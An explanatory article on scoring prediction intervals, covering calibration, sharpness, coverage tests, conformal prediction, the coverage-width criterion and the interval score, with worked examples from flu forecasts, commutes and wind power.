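# Scoring prediction intervals: calibration, sharpness, the Weighted Interval Score and what they leave out about ranking

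## What is a prediction interval, and what could make one good?

A prediction interval is a range of values with a stated probability of containing an outcome that is not yet known. An example is "between 18 and 24 degrees tomorrow, with 90% probability". Forecasters use intervals when a single number would hide their uncertainty and a full probability distribution would be more than most readers want. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score*, mention weather services, epidemiologists and forecasting competitions among the users.

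Prediction intervals are harder to judge than point forecasts, which give a single number. We can average the errors of point forecasts, but an interval either contains the outcome or misses it, and anyone can avoid misses by making the interval wide enough.

For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range in mid-November of 8,300 to 34,400 for the number of Americans hospitals would admit with confirmed influenza in the week ending 28 November. The count was 17,955, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a web page that republishes the hospitals' reports to CDC. That is within the range, but it is only mildly reassuring, because it is a single success and the top of the range is about four times the bottom. CDC's headline sentence also described the range only as "likely", and without a percentage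 nobody can work out how often such ranges should miss.

### Levels, quantiles and the central interval

The percentage is the interval's nominal level. Statisticians write it as 1 − α, where α is the probability the forecaster gives to the outcome falling outside the interval. A 90% interval has α = 0.1, so the forecaster expects the outcome to fall outside it one time in ten.

Suppose a commuter has timed 200 trips to work. Ten took less than 24 minutes, ten took more than 43, and the other 180 fell in between. If tomorrow resembles the past, [24, 43] is a 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's trip. Its endpoints are quantiles. The 0.05 quantile, 24 minutes, is the value with 5% of the probability below it. The 0.95 quantile is 43 minutes, and the 0.5 quantile is the median.

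Other ranges also have a 90% chance of containing tomorrow's trip. If twenty of the 200 trips took more than 39 minutes, "at most 39 minutes" qualifies, but all of its misses are late arrivals. The interval [24, 43] is a central interval because 5% of trips fall below it and 5% above. A central interval at level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, so anyone who knows its level also knows which two quantiles its endpoints represent.

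| Nominal level | α | Lower end is the quantile at | Upper end is the quantile at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Several central intervals together approximate a whole distribution fairly well. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts from many research teams, asked each team for a median and eleven central intervals, at levels from 10% to 98% (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). Each forecast therefore has 23 quantiles, and the same format works whether the expected number of deaths is five or five thousand.

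Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with confidence intervals, which concern a fixed but unknown quantity such as an average. After a few thousand rolls of a die, the confidence interval for the average roll is very narrow and close to 3.5. The prediction interval for the next roll still runs from about 1 to 6, and more rolls won't narrow it.

### Intervals for outcomes and intervals for risks

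Someone who forecasts next week's admissions will soon know the true number. But a doctor who tells a patient that her risk of diabetes is 45% will never find out whether 45% was right, because the patient either develops diabetes or doesn't, and neither outcome reveals the probability.

If a yes-or-no outcome is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the central 90% interval for an event with probability 0.45 is [0, 1], which rules out nothing. So modellers put the interval around the probability instead. Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Interval-Based AUC(iAUC)*, give the example of a diabetes screening model that puts a patient's risk at 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.65. If the whole interval lies above the risk at which doctors would treat, they may have grounds to treat at once. If it straddles that threshold, more tests or a specialist's opinion may be better. One common way to build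 such an interval is the bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of its training data and measures how much the patient's estimated risk varies.

Li and Engelhard call these ranges prediction intervals too, but "risk interval" is a safer name because the target is an unobserved probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. For admissions, one can measure it by counting how many outcomes fell inside their intervals. Li and Engelhard point out that for event probabilities, one can usually assess coverage only by simulation or by adding modelling assumptions.

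Observed outcomes can show whether predictions for a group were right on average. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 0.45 and a risk interval of [0.40, 0.50], and 450 of them fall ill. The average prediction was right. If every patient's true risk was 0.45, all 1,000 intervals contain the true risk. But if half the patients had a true risk of 0.25 and half had a true risk of 0.65, we would also expect 450 cases, and none of the intervals would contain the true risk. Unless some recorded feature separates the two halves, we cannot use the number of cases to tell these situations apart.

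### Calibration, sharpness and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster issues many 90% intervals, about 90% of the outcomes should fall inside them, and for central intervals about 5% should fall below and 5% above. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so nobody can assess it until the outcomes are known.

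Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it on the day they are issued. Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as they can, subject to calibration. The condition is needed because a very narrow interval in the wrong place is not useful.

A forecast can be calibrated without being sharp. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a forecast of the highest temperature in Seattle on Independence Day using only the local record of past Julys. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. It is calibrated by construction if the climate is stable, but it often lacks sharpness because it ignores the weather on 3 July.

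Discrimination is how well predictions separate cases with different outcomes. The commuter's interval of 24 to 43 minutes may be well calibrated over a year, but if she gives it every morning, it doesn't distinguish slow mornings from fast ones. A forecaster who watches the traffic reports might predict 24 to 31 minutes on one day and 35 to 47 on another. Those forecasts discriminate if the commute is slower on the days with the higher range. Likewise, a model that predicts stroke risk discriminates well if it mostly gives higher risks to patients who go on to have a stroke than to patients who don't.

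### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Under some rules, a forecaster can get a better expected score by reporting something she does not believe. A scoring rule is proper if this cannot happen.

Gneiting and Raftery state the condition as follows. Let S(P, x) be the score of a forecaster who announced the distribution P when x then occurred, and let S(P, Q) be the average of that score if outcomes really follow the distribution Q. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. The rule is proper if

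S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Read Q as what the forecaster believes. The inequality then means that no other announcement P has a higher expected score, by her own lights, than Q itself.

A rain forecast shows how a scoring rule can fail. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7 and announces a probability p. The outcome is coded 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Under the simplest form of the Brier score, her penalty is the squared gap between p and the outcome, so her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². If the penalty is instead the absolute gap, her expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p.

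| Announced probability | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (her belief) | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The squared penalty is proper because a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 does best by announcing 0.7. The plain penalty is improper, though it looks equally reasonable, because she does best under it by announcing that rain is certain.

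The condition changes slightly when a forecaster gives only an interval instead of a whole distribution. Her expected score must be best when the endpoints are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the distribution she believes in. Allen and colleagues call a score with this property consistent for the central interval. The usual choice is the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. In its common form, lower is better, the reverse of Gneiting and Raftery's convention.

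### The AUC

For yes-or-no outcomes the standard measure of discrimination is the AUC. Pick at random one case in which the event happened (a positive) and one in which it did not (a negative). The AUC is the probability that the model gave the positive the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(the scores tie).

Take five patients, two of whom later had a stroke.

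| Patient | Predicted risk | Stroke? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes |
| B | 0.4 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | no |
| D | 0.4 | no |
| E | 0.1 | no |

Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. Patient A has a higher predicted risk than C, D and E, which gives three points. Patient B's predicted risk is lower than C's (no points), tied with D's (half a point) and higher than E's (one point). The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75. Perfect separation would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

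AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, a name from signal detection. To draw it, we flag every patient whose risk reaches some threshold, then lower the threshold step by step, plotting the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged. At a threshold of 0.8, the model flags half the positives and no negatives. At 0.6, it flags half the positives and a third of the negatives. At 0.4, it flags all the positives and two thirds of the negatives, and at 0.1 it flags everyone. If we join the points with straight lines, starting from the origin, the area underneath is again 0.75.

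The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving all five leaves it at 0.75, although the predictions now mean something quite different.

### Ranking cases and ranking forecasters

The word "ranking" has two uses in this literature. One refers to the order in which a single model places cases, such as patient A above patient C and patient C above patient E. The AUC concerns this order. Li and Engelhard use the word in this sense, including when they argue that the usual interval measures leave ranking out.

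Writers on forecast evaluation more often use "ranking" to mean ordering forecasters by their scores. Gneiting and Raftery describe averaging each forecaster's scores over a fixed set of situations and ranking forecasters by those averages. They add that the averages are directly comparable only if everyone forecast the same situations, since some places and seasons are harder to predict than others. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) compares 26 teams' forecasts of US flu admissions in this way, using the Weighted Interval Score (WIS), which averages interval scores at several levels together with the error of the median. According to the abstract as reproduced by Signature Science, the forecast that combined the teams' models ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second.

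A table like that ranks forecasters. It doesn't show whether any of them ranked the cases correctly, for example by correctly predicting that one state would have more admissions than another.

### Local and pointwise

"Local" also causes confusion because it has a narrow technical meaning in scoring theory. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) calls a scoring rule local if it "depends solely on the probability assigned to the outcome". Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% probability to exactly 12 admissions, and 12 people are admitted. The first forecaster put her remaining 90% on 11 and 13, and the second put it all on 40. A local rule gives them the same score, while a rule that is sensitive to distance gives the first forecaster a better score.

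The standard local rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened or, for continuous outcomes, of the probability density at that point. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011) explain in *Proper local scoring rules* that it is essentially the only proper rule that is local in this strict sense, then widen the definition to allow rules that also use the density's derivatives at the outcome. Opinions differ on whether locality is desirable. Bracher and colleagues cite the statistician Robert Winkler's view that local rules can suit scientific inference better, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many practical decisions. They class the WIS as sensitive to distance and therefore not local.

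Li and Engelhard, however, describe measures such as the WIS as "fundamentally local and pointwise". They use "local" in a different sense, meaning that one scores each prediction against its own outcome and then averages the scores. "Pointwise" alone describes that property better. The WIS is pointwise but not local, while the logarithmic score is both. The AUC is not pointwise, because every term in it compares two cases.

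## How is calibration checked, and why count each kind of miss separately?

The simplest check on a set of prediction intervals is their coverage. If a forecaster issued n intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ] and the outcomes were yᵢ, the empirical coverage is

coverage = (number of cases with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / n.

Papers often abbreviate it to PICP, for "prediction interval coverage probability", as Pernot (2023) does in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*.

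### How far off can coverage be by chance?

Suppose a forecaster issues 100 intervals at the 90% level and 84 of them contain the outcome. If the intervals are calibrated and the cases are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the nominal level and n is the number of intervals. Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so 84% is two standard errors below the nominal 90%.

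A calibrated forecaster would get 84 hits or fewer about 4% of the time, and would be at least six hits away from 90, in either direction, about 6% of the time. So 84 hits suggest under-coverage but don't establish it. A 95% confidence interval for the forecaster's true coverage runs from roughly 75% to 91%, so the prediction intervals could have the right coverage or could be missing one outcome in four. With 840 hits in 1,000 cases, the standard error would be just under one percentage point, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the shortfall.

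This calculation understates the standard error when misses tend to occur together. A hundred flu forecasts might cover 50 US states in each of two weeks, and an early wave could push many states above their intervals at once. If hits in the same week have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The standard error then rises from 3 points to about 7, so 84 hits would not be unusual.

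### Misses below and misses above

For central 90% intervals, 5% of outcomes should fall below the interval and 5% above it, but total coverage doesn't show how the misses are split. For example, three hospital wards might each have 100 daily forecasts of admissions.

| | Outcome below the interval | Outcome inside | Outcome above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Ward B | 0 | 90 | 10 |
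| Ward C | 10 | 90 | 0 |

All three wards have 90% coverage, but a manager in ward B who hires enough nurses for the top of the interval is short-staffed one day in ten instead of the expected one day in twenty. In ward C, the same policy never leaves the ward short-staffed, but it wastes money. Neither pattern is likely to be luck, because if each miss were equally likely to fall on either side, all ten would land on the same side only once in 512 times. Detecting smaller imbalances takes more data, because the standard error of a 5% miss rate over 100 cases is 2.2 points.

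Three pairs of terms are easy to mix up here.

| Terms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss below, miss above | Where one outcome fell relative to its interval | For the interval [10, 20], an outcome of 8 is a miss below and 25 is a miss above |
| Under-coverage, over-coverage | How often a set of intervals contains the outcomes, compared with the nominal level | At the 90% level, 80% coverage is under-coverage and 97% is over-coverage |
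| Underprediction, overprediction | The direction of a forecast's error | If the outcome is 25, the forecast [10, 20] was too low, which is underprediction |

An outcome below the interval means the forecast was too high, so the miss counts as overprediction. Under-coverage can come from underprediction alone, overprediction alone or both. Misses can also be lopsided when there is over-coverage, for example if 97 of 100 outcomes fall inside the interval and the other three all fall above it. A forecast can also underpredict without a miss. If the forecast median was 14 and the outcome was 19, the forecast was too low even though the interval [10, 20] contained the outcome.

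### Why a signed average hides errors

Coverage errors can also cancel across groups of cases. Suppose half of a model's cases are easy and half are hard, and its 90% intervals cover 100% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. The signed errors, +10 and −10 points, average to zero, even though the intervals for hard cases miss twice as often as they should.

Coverage can also fall further below the target than it can rise above it. At the 90% level, a group's coverage can exceed the target by at most 10 points but fall short by as much as 90. If four groups have 100% coverage and a fifth group of the same size has 50%, the overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

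Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, avoid the cancellation by averaging the two errors separately. They train a model to estimate, for each case i, the probability ηᵢ that its interval contains the outcome, and then compute

shortfall = average of max(0, (1 − α) − ηᵢ)

excess = average of max(0, ηᵢ − (1 − α)).

In the example with easy and hard cases, the excess and the shortfall are each 0.05. Their sum, 0.10, is the average size of the error, while the excess minus the shortfall is the ordinary signed error, 0. Zhou and colleagues also report the share of cases that fall short of the target and the average shortfall among those cases, ignoring trivial deviations. In the example, half the cases fall short, by an average of 0.10. Together, these two numbers distinguish a slight problem that affects nearly all cases from a severe one that affects a few.

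The errors need separate totals because they affect users differently. Under-coverage leaves people unprepared, while over-coverage usually means they pay for precautions they don't need. Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, consider a power company that must commit to its output in advance. They assume a penalty of €200 per unit of coverage shortfall and €0.10 per unit of interval width, since wider intervals require more reserve capacity. With those penalties, their own method, which reduces shortfalls by widening intervals, cost the least on most of the eight datasets they costed. But on data from one solar plant it cost about €539,000, against €452,000 for a rival with narrower intervals, and different penalties could reverse either result.

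### From unconditional calibration to auto-calibration

A forecaster's miss rates can be right overall but wrong on particular occasions. Allen and colleagues set out three conditions of increasing strength. Below, L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval, which vary from forecast to forecast, and Y is the outcome.

**Unconditional calibration** requires the correct miss rate on each side over all forecasts together. For a continuous outcome,

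P(Y < L) = α/2 and P(Y > U) = α/2.

The calibration condition is looser for counts, because an outcome can equal an endpoint. The lower endpoint L only has to satisfy P(Y < L) ≤ α/2 ≤ P(Y ≤ L), and the upper endpoint has to satisfy the matching condition. For example, many Facebook posts get no comments, so the lower endpoint of a forecast may be 0. No outcome can fall below 0, and the forecaster shouldn't be penalized for that.

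**Isotonic calibration** is stronger. Forecasts are isotonically calibrated if no order-preserving correction, even one made with knowledge of the outcomes, would lower their overall interval score. A correction preserves order if, whenever both ends of one interval are at least as high as the corresponding ends of another, the same is true after the correction.

**Auto-calibration** is the strongest. It requires the correct miss rates for every interval the forecaster issues:

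P(Y < L | L, U) = α/2 and P(Y > U | L, U) = α/2.

To check this for the forecaster who watches the traffic reports, we would collect all the mornings when she predicted 24 to 31 minutes. About 5% of those trips should have taken less than 24 minutes, and about 5% more than 31. The same should hold for the mornings when she predicted 35 to 47, with those limits.

Auto-calibration implies isotonic calibration, which in turn implies unconditional calibration. Under auto-calibration, the miss rate on each side is α/2 for every interval, so its average over all intervals is also α/2. Unconditional calibration does not imply auto-calibration, because unequal miss rates can still average to α/2. Suppose mornings with the lower forecast and mornings with the higher one are equally common. If 10% of trips fell below the interval on the former and none did on the latter, the overall rate would still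 be 5%. The three conditions are equivalent when the outcome is continuous and the forecaster always gives the same interval. Isotonic calibration and auto-calibration are also equivalent if the true quantiles of the outcome, given the interval, never fall as the interval's ends rise.

Allen and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster who meets the weakest condition and fails the other two. Each day's outcome is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, around a level that the forecaster knows. The level varies from day to day, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecaster reports an equal mix of the correct distribution and a copy shifted one unit up or down, depending on a coin toss. In a simulation of 1,000 days, the forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 89% of the time, close to the 88% for an ideal forecaster.

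When the coin shifts the forecast up, about 9% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1% above, and these rates are reversed when it shifts the forecast down. Over many days, the misses average 5% on each side. But high intervals are more likely to be ones the coin shifted up, so for an interval centred on 2, about 8% of outcomes fall below and 2% above. Every interval this forecaster issues has 90% total coverage, so an analyst can find the fault only by counting misses below and above separately and comparing high intervals with low ones.

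An analyst can check unconditional calibration with a simple count. Auto-calibration is usually impossible to verify because forecasters rarely issue exactly the same interval twice, so most intervals have only one outcome. Isotonic calibration is a workable compromise because its ordering rule lets an analyst pool outcomes from different intervals. Allen and colleagues measure departures from isotonic calibration by splitting the interval score into parts. They recommend at least 500 cases, and more if many of the intervals are nested, because the ordering rule doesn't apply when one interval lies inside another.

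### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction methods turn a model's predictions into intervals with a guaranteed level of coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a 90% interval.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Use it to predict 99 other cases, the calibration set, and record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Call it q.
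4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

With m calibration cases, q is the k-th smallest error, where k is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. Ignoring ties, the interval contains the outcome exactly when that error is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate, but a bad model has large errors and therefore wide intervals.

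The guarantee applies to an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With a particular set of 99, long-run coverage will typically differ from 90% by a few points. The guarantee also does not apply to each side separately. If the model's predictions are systematically too low, nearly all the misses can fall above the intervals.

Most importantly, conformal prediction doesn't guarantee the right coverage for each kind of case. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes coverage as "right on average, but not necessarily for each individual". Suppose the model's errors never exceed 5 on easy cases but spread evenly between 0 and 20 on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, the interval's half-width q is about 16. An interval of plus or minus 16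 covers all the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, which averages to 90%.

Adapting the interval's width to each case can reduce the problem, but mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every case without further assumptions. Roughly, if a patient's combination of features is unique, past data can't rule out enormous errors for such patients.

Analysts usually test for such failures by dividing the cases into groups and averaging the groups' absolute coverage errors. Pernot notes that the groups should be small enough to approach individual cases but large enough for a statistical test to have reasonable power. With 20 cases per group, even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would show an average coverage error of about 5 percentage points by chance.

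Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict, from a case's features, whether its interval will contain the outcome. If coverage is 90% for every kind of case, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 90%. In the example above, always predicting 90% gives an average squared penalty of 0.09, while predicting 100% for easy cases and 80% for hard ones gives 0.08. The difference, 0.01, is the average squared coverage error. With a weaker classifier, the difference would be smaller, so in expectation the method can underestimate the error but not overestimate it, as long as analysts test the classifier on cases it wasn't trained on.

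### Misses that cluster in time

Exchangeability fails for most time series because the order of the data matters. Popa, Basu and Wells (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, note that the split conformal guarantee does not directly extend to time series. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) reports a case in which intervals for 22 steps ahead covered 87.1% of outcomes instead of 90%. The paper attributes the shortfall to a misspecified forecasting model, not to the choice of calibration data.

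Misses that cluster can be a problem even when long-run coverage is perfect. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work checked only unconditional coverage and implicitly assumed that forecast errors had constant variance, even when they clearly did not. He applied his approach to exchange rates, which have calm and turbulent periods. If an interval of fixed width covers 97% of outcomes on calm days and 62% on turbulent days, and a fifth of days are turbulent, overall coverage is exactly 90%. A bank that relied on that figure would be underprepared for turbulent days.

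Christoffersen's remedy was a test that compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. Good 90% intervals should have a 10% miss rate in both cases. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs of consecutive days, a miss followed 40 of the 100 misses but only 60 of the 900 hits. Overall coverage is 90%, but the miss rate is 40% after a miss and 6.7% after a hit. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model with two miss rates and a model with one. Here it is about 75, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

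Christoffersen's original test looks back only one period, so it can overlook misses that recur at the same hour every day without directly following one another. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found the test inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, using share-index futures during the trading day as an example. They studied a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's test instead.

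### Coverage within time windows

Many recent methods correct the intervals as outcomes arrive. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. It replaces the fixed α with a working level αₜ and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits offset one miss, so coverage settles at 90% over time, whatever the data do. Starting from α, the miss rate over T steps must lie within 0.91/(0.01 × T) of 10%. After 10,000 steps that is less than one percentage point. Over 24 steps the bound is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out.

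Misses can cluster in time, which matters to users who make decisions day by day. Sanchela and Anand show a wind power forecast, made without adaptive correction, that had 90.2% coverage over 1,000 steps but only 54.7% in the 24-hour windows they selected to illustrate the problem. If misses were independent, 11 misses in 24 hours would occur less than once in 100,000 days.

Researchers summarise coverage within windows in several ways. The table applies the main ones to two invented forecasters, each with four windows of 50 intervals at the 90% level. The steady forecaster's coverage is 88%, 92%, 88% and 92%. The erratic forecaster's is 100%, 100%, 100% and 60%.

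| Measure, in percentage points unless marked | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | 0 | 0 |
| Average shortfall | 1 | 7.5 |
| Average absolute gap | 2 | 15 |
| Root mean squared gap | 2 | 17.3 |
| Largest gap | 2 | 30 |
| Share of windows at or above 90% | 50% | 75% |

Sanchela and Anand use the average shortfall and the share of windows that reach the target. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses the root mean squared gap over windows of 100 steps, which gives extra weight to large gaps. *SPACE* (2026) reports the average absolute gap, its 90th percentile and the share of windows whose gap exceeds a tolerance. None of these gap measures separates under-coverage from over-coverage, so the average shortfall is useful to add.

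The last row of the table is misleading because the erratic forecaster looks better. Packing misses into a few windows leaves more windows clean. The same effect matters when reading Sanchela and Anand's main comparison, which covers nine wind, solar and hydropower datasets. With one of their forecasting models, standard adaptive conformal inference reached the target in 61% of windows on average, and their own variant reached it in 72%. They treat 61% as poor, although perfect 90% intervals with independent misses would reach the target in only 56% of 24-step windows, since that takes at least 22 hits.

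The variant also covered more outcomes overall, about 93% on most datasets, mostly with wider intervals. If misses were independent, 93% coverage would reach the target in 77% of windows, so over-coverage alone could explain the improvement. The standard method's average shortfall is better evidence of a real problem, because it was 3 to 6 points, while perfect intervals would average about 2.5.

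El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, report the largest gap over any window of 100 or 250 steps. This measure is sensitive to brief failures, but it also grows with the length of the record, because a longer record has more windows in which a large gap could occur by chance. They also tested recovery from a sudden jump of four standard deviations in the average forecast error. Coverage over the previous 100 steps stayed below 89% for 102 to 131 steps, depending on how late the outcomes arrived. Much of that time comes from the measure itself, since a burst of misses stays in a 100-step window for 100 steps even if the intervals recover at once.

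A method can also aim to control the miss rate within every window. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) describes an algorithm that gives a bounded interval only if a miss at that step would not push any later window containing the step over its miss allowance. Otherwise it abstains, which protects users in each window but sometimes leaves them without a useful interval.

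## How can width and misses be combined in one honest score?

A forecaster who knows nothing about a quantity can still achieve perfect 90% coverage. Nine times in ten she gives an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity, which cannot miss. The tenth time she gives one that is certain to miss, such as three to four seconds for a drive to work. If she picks those occasions at random and makes the interval far too low half the time and far too high the other half, her misses don't cluster in time or favor one side. Her intervals then satisfy unconditional calibration but give no information about the quantity.

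A score based on width alone is even easier to exploit. An interval from 31 to 31 minutes has zero width, so it gets the best possible score however often it misses. A useful score has to combine width with misses, but many plausible ways of doing so still reward a forecaster for reporting something she doesn't believe.

### Measuring width

The simplest measure is the mean width, the average of uᵢ − lᵢ over all the intervals. Engineers often divide it by the range R of the observed outcomes, so that the result has no units:

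normalised width = (average of uᵢ − lᵢ) / R.

Papers abbreviate this to PINAW or NMPIW. It is sensitive to outliers because R depends on only two outcomes. If a commuter's trips vary from 20 to 60 minutes, an interval 19 minutes wide has a normalised width of 0.475. If one trip behind a crash then takes 120 minutes, the same interval's normalised width falls to 0.19. Normalised widths are therefore safer for comparing methods on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

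*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also reports how much the interval widths vary, calculated as the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean. This ratio is zero if every interval has the same width. A higher ratio means the widths vary more from case to case, but it doesn't show that the right cases get the wide intervals.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

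Most writers start from the principle Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2007, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. It rules out both tricks above, provided that calibration means more than correct overall coverage.

Suppose nine days in ten are calm, with outcomes spread evenly over a range of 10 units, and one day in ten is turbulent, with outcomes spread evenly over 100 units. The forecaster knows which kind of day is coming. Her honest central 90% intervals are 9 units wide on calm days and 90 on turbulent days, an average of 17.1. If she instead covered the whole range on calm days and gave a single point on turbulent days, her coverage would still be 90% and her average width would fall by almost half, to 9, but her intervals would miss on the turbulent days, when people most need a warning.

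Auto-calibration, which requires the right miss rates for every interval the forecaster issues, would exclude the second strategy, but it can rarely be verified. The principle also doesn't specify how to trade calibration against sharpness. If one model has 88% coverage and another has 91% with intervals a fifth wider, "subject to calibration" doesn't determine which is better. With a finite sample, nearly every model's coverage differs slightly from the nominal level.

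### The coverage-width criterion

Around 2010 the engineer Abbas Khosravi and his colleagues proposed a single number for this purpose, the coverage-width criterion (CWC). They also trained neural networks to minimise it. *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (2019) summarises the reasoning as two rules: coverage should be at least the nominal level, and once it is, narrower intervals are better. In the form given by *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025), with W for normalised width, C for coverage and μ for the nominal level, the criterion is

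CWC = W if C ≥ μ

CWC = W × (1 + e^(η(μ − C))) if C < μ.

Lower is better. The constant η sets the severity of the penalty, and a common choice is 50.

With η = 50 and a nominal level of 90%, a model with 90 hits in 100 has a CWC equal to its width. With 89 hits, its CWC is 2.65 times its width, and with 84 hits it is 21 times its width. These are large penalties for differences that could easily be luck, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 100 independent cases gets fewer than 90 hits about 42% of the time.

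The criterion has a worse problem at the other extreme. Because it multiplies the penalty by the width, intervals of zero width have a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even if they never contain the outcome. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018) point this out in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* and report that networks trained on the criterion occasionally converged to zero-width intervals.

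Banning intervals of zero width, or requiring adequate coverage first, would not make the criterion proper, as Pinson and Tastu (2014) show in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*. They take an outcome between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², which makes values near either end likely and values near the middle rare. The correct central 90% interval is [0.017, 0.983], with a CWC of 0.966. A forecaster who announces [0, 1] nine times in ten and the single point 0.5 the rest of the time also has 90% coverage, but her average width is only 0.9. Her CWC is therefore better than that of the perfect forecast.

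Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) responded with a short note, *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, on how the criterion had affected their published intervals and on other ways to build and evaluate them. The counterexample is simple arithmetic, so no choice of η fixes the criterion, but researchers still use it. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) makes it the primary measure, on the grounds that neither coverage nor width is enough alone.

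Pearce and colleagues designed a replacement that adds the coverage penalty to the width instead of multiplying them, and counts the width only of intervals that contain their outcomes. This removes the incentive to shrink every interval to a point and handles Pinson and Tastu's example, but it still fails on the example of calm and turbulent days. The honest forecaster's successful intervals have an average width of 17.1, compared with 10 for the forecaster who gives up on turbulent days. Both have 90% coverage, so neither incurs a coverage penalty, and the second forecaster gets the better score. Any formula that uses only total coverage and average width can be manipulated this way, because a forecaster can cover more outcomes on easy days, when narrow intervals are enough, and take her misses on hard days.

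### The interval score

The interval score avoids the problem by charging for each miss separately, according to its size. For an interval [l, u] at level 1 − α and an outcome y,

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(0, l − y) + (2/α) × max(0, y − u).

The first term is the width. The other two are zero unless the outcome falls outside the interval, in which case one of them is positive, depending on the side of the miss. At the 90% level, 2/α is 20, so each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width.

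The commuter's 90% interval of 24 to 43 minutes is 19 minutes wide. If the trip takes 30 minutes, the interval contains the outcome and the score is 19. If it takes 46 minutes, the outcome is 3 minutes above the interval and the score is 19 + 20 × 3 = 79.

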